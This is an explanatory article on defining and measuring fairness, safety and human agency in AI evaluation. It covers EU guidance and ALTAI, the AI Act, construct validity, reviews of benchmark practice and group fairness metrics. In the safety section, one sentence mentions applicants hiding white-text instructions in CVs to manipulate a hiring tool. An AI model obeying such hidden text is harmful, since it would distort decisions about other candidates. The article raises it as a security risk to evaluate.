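# How fairness, safety and human agency are defined and measured in trustworthy AI evaluation

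## What trustworthy AI means and what EU guidance asks for

Governments, companies and researchers use the term "trustworthy AI" for AI systems that people have good reason to rely on. Organisations disagree about which qualities such a system needs, but many list fairness, safety and respect for human agency. Human agency is people's ability to form their own goals and to make and carry out their own informed decisions. Trustworthy AI evaluation means checking whether a system has these qualities.

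*Employment*, a European Commission page of worked examples, describes a tool that shortlists job applicants. It reads CVs and other data on candidates and compares them with a job description or with past hiring. It then gives each candidate a score, a rank or a label such as "high fit". Recruiters may overrule the tool, but its scores are a main input to their decisions.

Suppose the vendor wants to show that this tool is fair, safe and respectful of human agency. For fairness, an evaluator might compare how often women and men make the shortlist, or check whether candidates with disabilities rank lower. Safety is harder to define because a bad shortlist injures nobody physically. It could mean that the ranking is accurate, that applicants cannot game it, or that recruiters have a fallback when the software fails. Human agency involves at least the recruiter, who should be able to disagree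 with the ranking, and the applicant, who should be able to find out that software ranked her and do something about it. Two competent evaluators could choose different criteria and reach opposite verdicts on the same tool.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not there is good reason to. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that give people good reason to rely on a system.

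Researchers often measure trust by asking people about it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who had used an AI fact-checker rated ten statements from 1 to 5, using scales from McKnight and colleagues (2002). One statement was "I can always rely on the AI system to find information about claims". Others concerned the system's honesty and the good intentions behind its development. A participant could give the fact-checker a high trust score simply because it wrote fluently, so researchers need a separate test to measure its accuracy.

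In hiring, people can trust an AI system that is not trustworthy. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models that people consult for workplace advice, cites research by Wilson and Caliskan on models that screen résumés. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85% of cases, and never favoured names associated with Black men over names associated with White men. In a separate experiment, people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI help chose across groups at equal rates. People may have followed the recommendations out of haste as much as confidence, but they still relied on an untrustworthy system, and their freedom to disagree with it did not protect the candidates.

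*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) adapts the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust between people, in which trusting someone with a task means believing she is committed to it and relying on her to follow through. For Ferrario, an AI system is trustworthy if it meets a set of commitments that fit its intended use, such as a level of accuracy or a safeguard against bias, and its documentation should specify how far it will meet each one. In his hospital example, a provider retrains a system for prioritising emergency patients and adds new fairness constraints after a disease outbreak. Although accuracy holds steady, Ferrario counts the result as a different system because it now has different commitments to meet, unless the provider had planned for such changes in advance.

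A weakness of this account is that a provider could promise very little and keep every promise. Somebody has to decide which commitments a system should have. In the EU, an expert group took on that job.

### The 2019 Guidelines and the 2020 Assessment List

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body, in June 2018. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) the following April. The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, meaning that it complies with the law, respects ethical principles and values, and is reliable both technically and in its social setting.

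This definition rests on four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out what a system does and why). The group derived seven requirements from these principles. Three of them correspond to the three criteria, or qualities to judge, in the hiring example: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; and diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The other four are privacy and data governance, transparency, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability.

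The Guidelines included a draft list of questions for checking a system against the requirements. Organisations tried it out in the second half of 2019, and the group interviewed fifty companies in depth and ran two public questionnaires. In July 2020 it published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment*. Organisations answer its questions about the AI systems they build, buy or use. They should first carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, whose sample questions cover discrimination, children's rights, data protection and freedom of expression.

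| Requirement | Components in ALTAI | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human agency and autonomy; human oversight | "Could the AI system affect human autonomy by generating over-reliance by end-users?" |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack and security; general safety; accuracy; reliability, fall-back plans and reproducibility | "How exposed is the AI system to cyber-attacks?" |
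| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias; accessibility and universal design; stakeholder participation | "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" |

Each row bundles together things that an evaluator would have to test separately.

Human oversight means that the people monitoring a system can understand, correct, override or stop it. The High-Level Expert Group distinguishes three arrangements. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision. The group says this is often neither possible nor desirable. A human on the loop can intervene during design and monitors the system as it runs. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its social effects, and decides whether and when to use it. The oversight questions cover the supervisors' training and powers, including whether they have a "stop button"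 to abort an operation safely.

The agency questions concern a wider group, namely everyone who uses the system or is affected by its decisions. They cover whether these people might mistake its output for a human judgement, and whether the system could foster attachment or addiction, or manipulate them. A shortlisting tool can do well on oversight, with a trained recruiter reviewing every ranking, while the applicant doesn't know that software ranked her. Conversely, an AI tool that helps a candidate tailor her CV to a vacancy may support her agency without anyone supervising it.

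Safety covers even more ground, including security, accuracy and fall-back plans. For a hiring tool, security includes whether an applicant can manipulate the software by hiding instructions in white text on her CV. Accuracy can be tested by comparing the tool's rankings with how well people later did the job. Fall-back plans cover whether recruiters know what to do when the tool returns a low-confidence score. A good result on any of these is weak evidence about the others. The group also changed how it classified some topics between documents. The Guidelines, as summarised in the Insight Centre's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, placed the fall-back plan with general safety, while ALTAI placed it with reliability. Fundamental rights had been a component of human agency and oversight but became the subject of the separate impact assessment.

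The fairness requirement combines the treatment of groups with two quite different matters: whether people with disabilities can use the interface, for instance with a screen reader, and whether the people the system affects had a say in its design. Its introduction also mentions companies colluding on prices, but no question covers this. The group's glossary gives fairness a substantive side, equal treatment of individuals or groups, and a procedural side, the ability to seek and obtain relief when someone violates one's rights. However, the question about building in redress comes under accountability, so an evaluator who scored the shortlisting tool on the fairness questions alone would not check whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

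Broad headings probably help in a list meant to make organisations think of problems they might miss. But anyone who wants a single score for "safety" or "fairness" has to decide which of the issues under that heading the score should measure.

### What ALTAI leaves to the assessor

ALTAI is voluntary. The Commission's page *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* describes it as a checklist for developers and deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. They may drop questions or add their own. The expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the seven requirements. The group recommends a multidisciplinary team, with members such as designers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers. The examples do not include job applicants or other people the system affects, though some later questions cover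 whether the organisation consulted them.

The questions themselves give the assessor even more freedom. Under general safety, the group asks "Did you define risks, risk metrics and risk levels" for each use of the system, so the assessor decides what counts as a risk, how to measure it and how much of it is tolerable. All ten questions under that heading begin with "Did you" and record what the organisation has done. An organisation could truthfully answer yes to all of them and still have a dangerous system if it did those things badly.

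On fairness, the group similarly asks whether the organisation's definition is in common use, whether the organisation considered other definitions, whether it consulted the affected communities about the right one, and whether it has metrics to test the definition it chose. The group doesn't specify a definition or an acceptable gap between groups of people. The vendor of the shortlisting tool could therefore answer yes to the question about metrics even if it carefully measured fairness by its chosen definition and found that women reach the shortlist half as often as equally qualified men.

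Evaluators also have to choose how to measure accuracy. The glossary describes it informally as the share of predictions that a model gets right, but a footnote warns that this may be the wrong measure for a given application. If 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, for example, a hiring tool that rejects everyone is right in 950 cases and scores 95%. The group suggests also monitoring false positives (here, unsuitable people whom the tool shortlists) and false negatives (suitable people whom it rejects), but does not say how many of either are acceptable.

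ALTAI's lack of fixed thresholds is defensible, because no single threshold would make sense for hiring software, a driver-assistance system and a medical scanner, and the group's declared aim was to encourage "thoughtful reflection". As a result, however, two organisations can both complete ALTAI in good faith and get results that nobody can compare.

*Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) reports the developers' ALTAI self-assessment of AgeX, a system that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. The lowest scores were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. ALTAI's published questions have no point values, so these scores depend on some method of converting answers into numbers. In response to the agency score, the developers added a disclaimer to the software affirming their respect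 for human autonomy. The disclaimer does not give anyone a new way to question an age estimate. The developers concluded that the five requirements with higher scores needed no changes. Because this was a self-assessment, they both chose the remedy and judged whether it was enough.

Other researchers have criticised the same looseness. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposal for checking AI ethics against users' requirements, cites an earlier review's criticisms that ALTAI does not help an organisation judge its progress on AI ethics and offers few recommendations that industry can act on. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) finds that tools based on ethical principles consider both technology and society but often cannot quantify much, whereas software toolkits that compute metrics are precise but cover fewer aspects of trustworthiness. It proposes adding algorithmic measurement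 to the expert group's requirements, which should make self-assessment less subjective, although someone would still have to choose the algorithms.

The seven requirements are still in use. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (October 2026), a training framework, takes its structure from ALTAI and classifies the measures an organisation can take as technical, organisational, or both. Adopting a safety policy and enforcing it with technical controls counts as both. This difference may not be clear from an ALTAI answer. When an organisation says it has a procedure against over-reliance, it may mean a working feature of the software or a paragraph in a staff handbook.

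### From guidance to the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI, adopted much of this vocabulary and made part of it compulsory. *Recital 27* describes the seven requirements of the 2019 Guidelines as non-binding principles. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which the Commission's overview, *AI Act*, defines as those whose use can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. Some are safety components of regulated products. Others serve a purpose listed in *Annex III*, such as grading students, judging creditworthiness or filtering job applications. The shortlisting tool is therefore high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, while the European Commission exempts software that only schedules the interviews. Among the rules for high-risk systems, Article 10, on data governance, is closest to the fairness requirement because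 it requires providers to examine their data for possible bias. Article 9, on risk management, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, correspond to safety. Article 14 covers human oversight, but none of these rules is devoted to the wider idea of agency, which appears mainly in the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. *Recital 165* encourages codes of conduct through which providers of other systems can voluntarily adopt the same requirements. The duties for Annex III systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

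## How a principle is turned into a measurement

An organisation that follows the EU guidance has to choose its own definition of fairness, safety or human agency, and its own way of scoring it. Social scientists have a similar problem when they measure ideology, democracy or media bias, because nobody can observe these things directly and people disagree about what the words mean. Researchers use the term "operationalisation" for turning an abstract criterion into something they can observe and score.

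Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluators should learn from how social scientists turn concepts into measurements. They adapt a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier that separates four levels: the broad concept, the precise definition that an evaluator chooses, the instrument, and the score.

### From a broad concept to a score

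Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much a language model's output demeans social groups, which is Wallach and colleagues' main example. The broad concept covers every social group and everything that anyone might find demeaning. To define it precisely, the evaluator picks some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. She lists the kinds of wording that count as demeaning, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. She also decides how to combine the evidence, in this case by adding up the counts for each kind of wording.

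The instrument is whatever the evaluator applies to a collection of the model's outputs to get a score. Here it consists of the people who read the outputs, the guidelines they follow and the procedure that adds up their counts. Other instruments include formulas, questionnaires, checklists and benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers.

Each step can go wrong. When an evaluator defines the broad concept, she can leave out something that matters. The list above omits slurs, and disabled people might point out that calling them "inspirational" can be demeaning too. The definition can also include too much, such as all rude text.

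A software bug might make an instrument depart from its definition, for example by dropping one kind of wording from the total. Often, though, the instrument's designers have no precise definition to follow. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping in language models, depend on the judgement of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. According to Wallach and colleagues, both benchmarks define a stereotype only broadly, so the crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, say, a true generalisation about a group counts as one. If they disagreed, the resulting score mixes several definitions.

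An evaluator can apply a good instrument to the wrong data. Outputs from ordinary conversations show what a typical user will encounter, but they are weak evidence of how the model responds to provocation. Before a model's release there are no ordinary conversations to sample, so evaluators sometimes have another model play the user. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, handled requests from simulated shoppers. The agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

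People can also read more into a score than the definition allows. For example, a sales brochure may cite a low count of demeaning phrases about three groups as evidence that a model is fair. Acting on the score can also do harm. Wallach and colleagues warn that a company that suppresses everything its instrument flags might block text that disabled people want when they ask for help writing about their own lives.

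A written definition, separate from the instrument, lets more people take part in the argument. A disabled job applicant can say whether "inspirational" belongs on the list without being able to read the scoring code. A separate definition also helps people work out what they disagree about. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that recent disputes over fairness formulas are really about what fairness means, and therefore about values, which better mathematics cannot settle. If two evaluators share a definition but get different scores, they can look for the fault in their instruments or data.

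In practice, evaluators go back and forth between these steps. Wallach and colleagues accept that cost and feasibility will often make evaluators revise the definition. This is reasonable if they do it openly, but they could end up defining "demeaning text" as whatever the cheapest classifier detects. The framework's clearest benefit is that it gives critics something specific to object to. The paper supports the framework with worked examples, but has no experiment showing that evaluators who follow it get better scores.

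### Validity and reliability

Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures the concept it is said to measure. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach use height to introduce measurement error. If a person's true height is *h*, then the *n*th measurement of it is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error in that measurement. If the errors are random and average out to zero, the mean of many measurements gets closer and closer to *h*. Large random errors make an instrument unreliable, but repeating the measurement helps.

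Systematic errors push the results in one direction, and averaging doesn't remove them. On dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averages from a million profiles would be very stable but too high, and they would overstate the height difference between men and women. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models to judge other models' output, links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

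Many American school districts have scored teachers with statistical models based on changes in their pupils' test results. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so the measurement looks unreliable. But an AI model's score can change even when the measurement is reliable, because the company may have updated the model between tests and changed its behaviour.

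A reliable instrument can still measure the wrong thing. Some American healthcare providers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex health problems. The software predicts what each patient's care will cost and uses that cost as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose research Jacobs and Wallach cite, studied one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs because they had different access to care, a problem that repeating the prediction would not have exposed.

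No single test establishes construct validity, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence:

- Content validity concerns coverage. The instrument should capture all the relevant parts of the concept.
- Convergent validity is evidence that different instruments for the same concept give similar results. Sarah Wysocki, another teacher, got a low score from a statistical model although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all rated her highly.
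- Discriminant validity is evidence that instruments for different concepts give different results. Demeaning text is often hostile too, so scores for the two should overlap somewhat. If they are almost identical, the supposed measure of demeaning text may only be detecting hostility.
- Predictive validity is evidence that a score predicts something relevant that did not go into it, such as complaints from users.

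Agreement between instruments can mislead when they share a flaw. COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant in the US justice system is to reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach point out that its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests. All these tools would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people. Such agreement, called convergent validity, therefore counts for much more when other evidence already supports one of the instruments. Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI benchmarks, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares fifty-six of them.

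### An invented example: two scores for accessibility

In an invented example, a company wants to show that its job application website is accessible. The EU's expert group treats accessibility as part of fairness. Two evaluators each give the website an accessibility score. One uses a checklist of 50 technical items, such as whether every image has a text description and whether every button has a label that a screen reader can read aloud. The website passes 48 of them, for a score of 96%. The other evaluator asks 20 blind people to submit an application without help, and 12 succeed, for a score of 60%.

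| Level | Checklist | User test |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | People with disabilities can use the website | People with disabilities can use the website |
| Precise definition | The website follows a set of technical rules | A blind person can submit an application without help |
| Instrument | 50 items, each marked pass or fail and counted equally | 20 blind participants and one task, which each completes or doesn't |
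| Score | 48 of 50 (96%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

The two evaluators started from the same concept but defined it differently. One measured a property of the website, and the other measured what people managed to do with it. Their scores could differ even if neither made a mistake.

The checklist counts every item equally, so a missing description on a decorative photo lowers the score as much as an unlabelled "submit" button. One failed item could explain most of the eight unsuccessful applications. The user test measures what matters to applicants, but it included only 20 people. If they were a random sample of blind applicants, a 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate would run from about 39% to 78%, which is wide but still far below 96%. The test also provides no evidence about deaf applicants or people who cannot use a mouse, whom the checklist may cover.

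If the first evaluator repeated the checklist, she would probably get 48 again. The checklist is therefore reliable, but this doesn't show that it measures whether people can apply for a job.

The gap between 96% and 60% suggests poor convergent validity, but one website isn't enough to establish it. The evaluators would have to use both instruments on, say, thirty websites. If the sites that passed more checklist items also had higher completion rates, the checklist would be a cheap and useful way to rank websites, although a score of 96% wouldn't mean that 96% of blind people can apply. If the scores were unrelated, at least one instrument would be a poor measure of accessibility.

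The user test's discriminant validity needs to be checked too. The evaluator could give the same task to 20 sighted people. If only 12 succeeded, the form would probably be confusing for everyone, and the 60% would reflect general usability more than accessibility.

A blind applicant would care most about the completion rate, while the developer repairing the website would find the list of failed items more useful. A company that can choose which number to publish has a reason to prefer 96%.

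### Many measures of fairness, few of human agency

Evaluators have dozens of instruments for some criteria and almost none for others. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, looked for ways to score all seven of the expert group's requirements. Their search returned 971 papers. After screening these and following up citations, they based their findings on 63 publications.

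In the review, fairness had by far the most metrics. Some compare groups such as women and men, some apply to individuals, and some cover several characteristics at once, such as race and gender. Technical robustness and safety also had several metrics, including how often a simulated attack succeeds. The review concluded that no metrics were available for human agency and oversight.

Even within fairness, coverage was uneven. The paper found no established metrics for accessible design, and assessments of whether affected people took part in a system's design were mostly questions about whether anyone had consulted them. An organisation could compute many fairness metrics without learning whether blind people can use its product.

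The review may exaggerate the contrast between fairness and agency, because its search terms included "bias" and "fairness" but not "safety", "agency" or "oversight". McCormack and Bendechache also use "metric" mainly to mean something an evaluator can calculate from interactions with the AI system. An experiment on whether people notice and correct a system's mistakes produces numbers, but it might not count as a metric in this sense.

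Still, a review with a different design supports a similar conclusion. For *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (2024), Kowald, Scher and colleagues searched separately for each of six requirements and selected 183 publications. They treat human oversight as one way to support human agency, and call agency "probably the most challenging concept to verify".

In the absence of metrics for human agency and oversight, McCormack and Bendechache suggest criteria an evaluator could use. Some concern control, such as whether a person can stop the system. Others are users' satisfaction with the system, their trust in it and their understanding of it. For a mortgage-lending system, they would include the satisfaction of both the bank and the applicants. The suggestion has some support, since they cite research in which trust rose with people's control over the system. Asking people how they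 feel also takes few resources.

Satisfaction is a poor measure of agency because people's answers would mostly reflect whether they got the outcome they wanted. An applicant who gets her mortgage will probably be satisfied even if she had no way to question the decision, while one who is refused may be unhappy despite a clear explanation and a proper appeal.

A satisfaction survey could miss threats to human agency. People may like a system because it makes decisions for them. They have no reason to complain about manipulation they don't know about, and they may be very content with an app that fosters addiction.

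Trust is an even worse measure of human agency. If people trust an inaccurate system so much that they stop checking its answers, their trust score rises even though they become less able to make informed decisions. An evaluator who used trust to measure agency would record this as an improvement.

Evidence about what people know and can do would be more convincing. Kowald and colleagues propose starting from the conditions that agency depends on: whether people know enough about AI, whether they can understand the system, and whether human oversight takes place as intended. A system could meet all these conditions and still restrict people's choices. Kowald and colleagues add that it may be possible to establish when agency is missing. For example, an evaluator who shows that rejected applicants have no way to contest a decision could count that as a failure without a complete theory of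 agency.

### How often researchers define and check what they measure

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. They found 241 papers from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that engaged with the concept in substance. Those papers shared no common definition of trustworthiness, and the reviewers sorted their definitions into seven themes, ranging from transparency and auditing to technical reliability and people's tendency to see AI as human. Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers and safety in only 3.

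The measures varied as much as the definitions. Some researchers gave participants questionnaires or recorded how often they followed the AI's advice. Others calculated the system's accuracy, held interviews or examined documentation. Mehrotra and colleagues criticise the field for treating trust and trustworthiness as the same thing. A high "trustworthiness" score could therefore mean that a system works well or that participants liked it.

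The reviewers found no explicit verification or validation in 34 of the 43 papers. They define verification as objective evidence that a system has the qualities in question, and validation as such evidence from real-world use. About a third of the papers were normative, meaning that they argued about what ought to be the case, so they would not be expected to report test results. Even if all of these are among the 34, the reviewers found neither verification nor validation in roughly 20 empirical papers.

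The sample leaves out the large technical conferences, most work by companies and governments, and papers that measure fairness or safety without using the word "trustworthiness". Western institutions are also over-represented at both conferences.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) addresses similar questions about benchmarks for language models. For the study, 29 experts examined 445 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each presenting a benchmark.

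| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave a definition that is widely agreed | about 41% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar concepts | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

About 22% of the benchmarks gave no definition, and another 37% gave a contested one (47.8% of the definitions given). A contested definition is not necessarily a fault, because some concepts, such as the reviewers' example of "harmlessness", have no agreed meaning and anyone who measures them has to choose one. A missing definition is more serious because readers cannot judge whether the test items fit the concept being measured.

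Most benchmark papers don't include the statistics readers need to judge whether a difference in rank could be due to chance. If a second website in the invented example had helped 14 of 20 blind people to apply, chance could easily explain its lead over the website that helped 12. Checking convergent validity requires at least a comparison with similar benchmarks, which only about a third of the papers made.

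Many benchmarks also did not closely reflect real use. Fewer than 10% consisted of complete real-world tasks, and 39% included test items chosen because the data were easy to get.

The review's own percentages have limited reliability. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those from specialist venues. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks, about 36, concerned alignment, which covers whether a model behaves as people intend, so the overall percentages may not hold for tests of fairness or safety.

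Two reviews from 2026 cover newer work but count different things. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety, published up to June 2026. It takes its figure for the use of statistics, 16%, from Bean and colleagues, so it can't show whether practice has improved since. It also covers the problem of saturation, which occurs when the best models' scores are so close together that a benchmark barely separates them. It cites a 2026 analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Neither fairness nor human agency is among the review's eight research topics.

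A benchmark's scorer, the part that turns an answer into a score, is often a person or another AI model, so it matters whether different scorers agree. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two scorers that each passed 90% of answers at random would still agree 82% of the time. Caban examined 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and, in 26 of them, found no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. He checked his coding with three AI models. He selected the papers by hand to cover the main types of failure, so the share may not be typical of the field.

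A badly designed task can give misleading results even when scorers agree. Caban cites a case in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. He also cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% of the evaluations covered technical performance, but only 30% covered human-centred questions and 15% covered both.

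## Measuring fairness

Researchers designed most fairness metrics for systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. These metrics usually compare two groups of people. Some compare how often the system approves people in each group, some how often it makes mistakes, and others how often its approvals turn out well. A system can look fair on one comparison and unfair on another, so an evaluator who reports a single score has to choose which comparison to use.

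### Comparing groups

Suppose a lender's system handles 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, it approves 80% of the people who would repay a loan and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 300 |
| Would repay and get approval | 400 | 240 |
| Would not repay | 500 | 700 |
| Would not repay but get approval | 100 | 140 |
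| All approvals | 500 (50%) | 380 (38%) |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 63% |

In the formulas below, G is a person's group, Y = 1 means the person would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means the system approves the loan. A vertical bar means "given that", so P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability of approval for someone in group A.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, holds when the system approves the same share of each group:

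P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The lender's system fails, with 50% against 38%. The impact ratio turns the same comparison into a fraction by dividing the lower approval rate by the higher one:

impact ratio = 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces the ratio of one group's selection rate to another's back to the four-fifths rule in US employment law. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Fairness researchers now apply the 80% threshold far beyond employment, and by their convention a ratio of 0.76 fails.

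The impact ratio can mislead in small samples. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but chance could easily explain the gap. The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts approvals or refusals. A bank that approves 99% of one group and 96% of another has an impact ratio of 0.97, yet it refuses people in the less-favoured group four times as often.

The four-fifths rule has lost much of its official backing. It comes from guidelines issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies, which US employers had used for 50 years. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on unequal outcomes were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) reported that the EEOC had also proposed rescinding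 the framework that contains the four-fifths rule, though experts advised employers to keep checking for adverse impact. The EEOC has since approved a final rule rescinding the framework, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The impact ratio is still used elsewhere, including in New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software.

Demographic parity has a more basic weakness, which Hardt, Price and Srebro described in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A lender can achieve it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. In the example, approving 20 more people in group B would raise the impact ratio to 0.80, enough to pass the four-fifths rule, even if all 20 later defaulted. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 500 people in A and 300 in B, for an impact ratio of 0.60, lower than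 the imperfect system's.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds instead, which compares people who would repay with each other, and people who would not repay with each other:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The upper line sets the groups' true positive rates (TPR) equal, where the TPR is the system's approval rate among people who would repay. The lower line does the same for their false positive rates (FPR), the approval rate among people who would not repay. The lender's system satisfies both, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in each group. Equal opportunity, a looser criterion, requires only equal true positive rates.

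Even specialists can get these definitions wrong. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard fairness metrics but defines equalised odds as equal true positive rates and equal false negative rates. A false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate, so this definition is equivalent to equal opportunity. It would ignore any difference between groups in how often a lending system approves people who go on to default.

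Measuring equalised odds also requires knowing whether each applicant would repay, but a lender only observes this for the applicants it approves. An evaluator has to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, or use data from a period when the lender approved almost everyone.

Predictive parity starts from the decision and looks at what happens next. It holds when approved applicants are equally likely to repay in each group:

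P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

This probability is the positive predictive value (PPV). It is 80% in group A and 63% in group B, so the system fails.

Calibration is the matching idea for systems that give a score instead of a decision. If S is the predicted probability of repayment, calibration within groups means that

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

for every score s. Of the people with a score of 0.7, for instance, 70% repay in each group. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once the lender sets a cut-off, because the people above the cut-off may have higher scores on average in one group than in the other.

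All these metrics depend on how the evaluator groups people. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of White men, White women, Black men and Black women as applicants, and approves 70% of White men and Black women but only 30% of White women and Black men. The approval rate is 50% for men, for women, for Black applicants and for White applicants. The lender satisfies demographic parity by sex and by race, and the evaluator can see the disparity only by comparing all four groups.

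### Comparing individuals

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, is the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. In symbols:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here d(x, x′) is how different applicants x and x′ are, M(x) gives the probabilities that the system approves or refuses applicant x, and D measures how far apart those probabilities are for the two applicants. Two applicants who barely differ must therefore have almost the same chance of a loan.

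Hardt and colleagues point out that d is difficult to choose. Two applicants might have the same income and savings, but one has a two-year gap in her employment after having a child. People would argue about whether the gap makes her a different kind of applicant, and the formula can't be used until somebody has settled that question.

Counterfactual fairness concerns a single person. It holds if the system would probably have made the same decision had she belonged to another group:

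P(Ŷ_A = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(Ŷ_B = 1 | X = x, G = B)

In this formula, x is what the lender knows about an applicant in group B, Ŷ_B is the decision she receives as a member of group B, and Ŷ_A is the decision she would receive if she belonged to group A. Comparing the two requires a causal model of how group membership affects the applicant's other attributes. If a female applicant had been a man, her salary, career and credit history might also have been different. An evaluator who changes only "female" to "male" on the form misses these indirect effects.

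Hardt and colleagues use the term "fairness through unawareness" for deleting the field that records group membership. They explain that this fails to make a system fair because the system can often infer the group from other data, such as a postcode.

### Why unequal base rates force a conflict

The lender's system satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity. Better engineering could not make it satisfy all three, because the groups have different base rates. A base rate, p, is the share of a group that actually has the outcome being predicted, here 50% in A and 30% in B.

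The approved applicants in a group consist of people who would repay, who make up TPR·p of the group, and people who would not, who make up FPR·(1 − p). The share of approved applicants who repay is therefore

PPV = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

Dividing PPV by 1 − PPV gives a simpler version in terms of odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p)

Knowing that the system approved someone multiplies the odds that they will repay by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In group A, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, an 80% probability of repayment. In group B, they rise from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, a 63% probability. Equalised odds requires the multiplier to be the same for both groups, so groups that start with different odds must end with different odds.

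The approval rate has a similar formula:

approval rate = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p) = FPR + p·(TPR − FPR)

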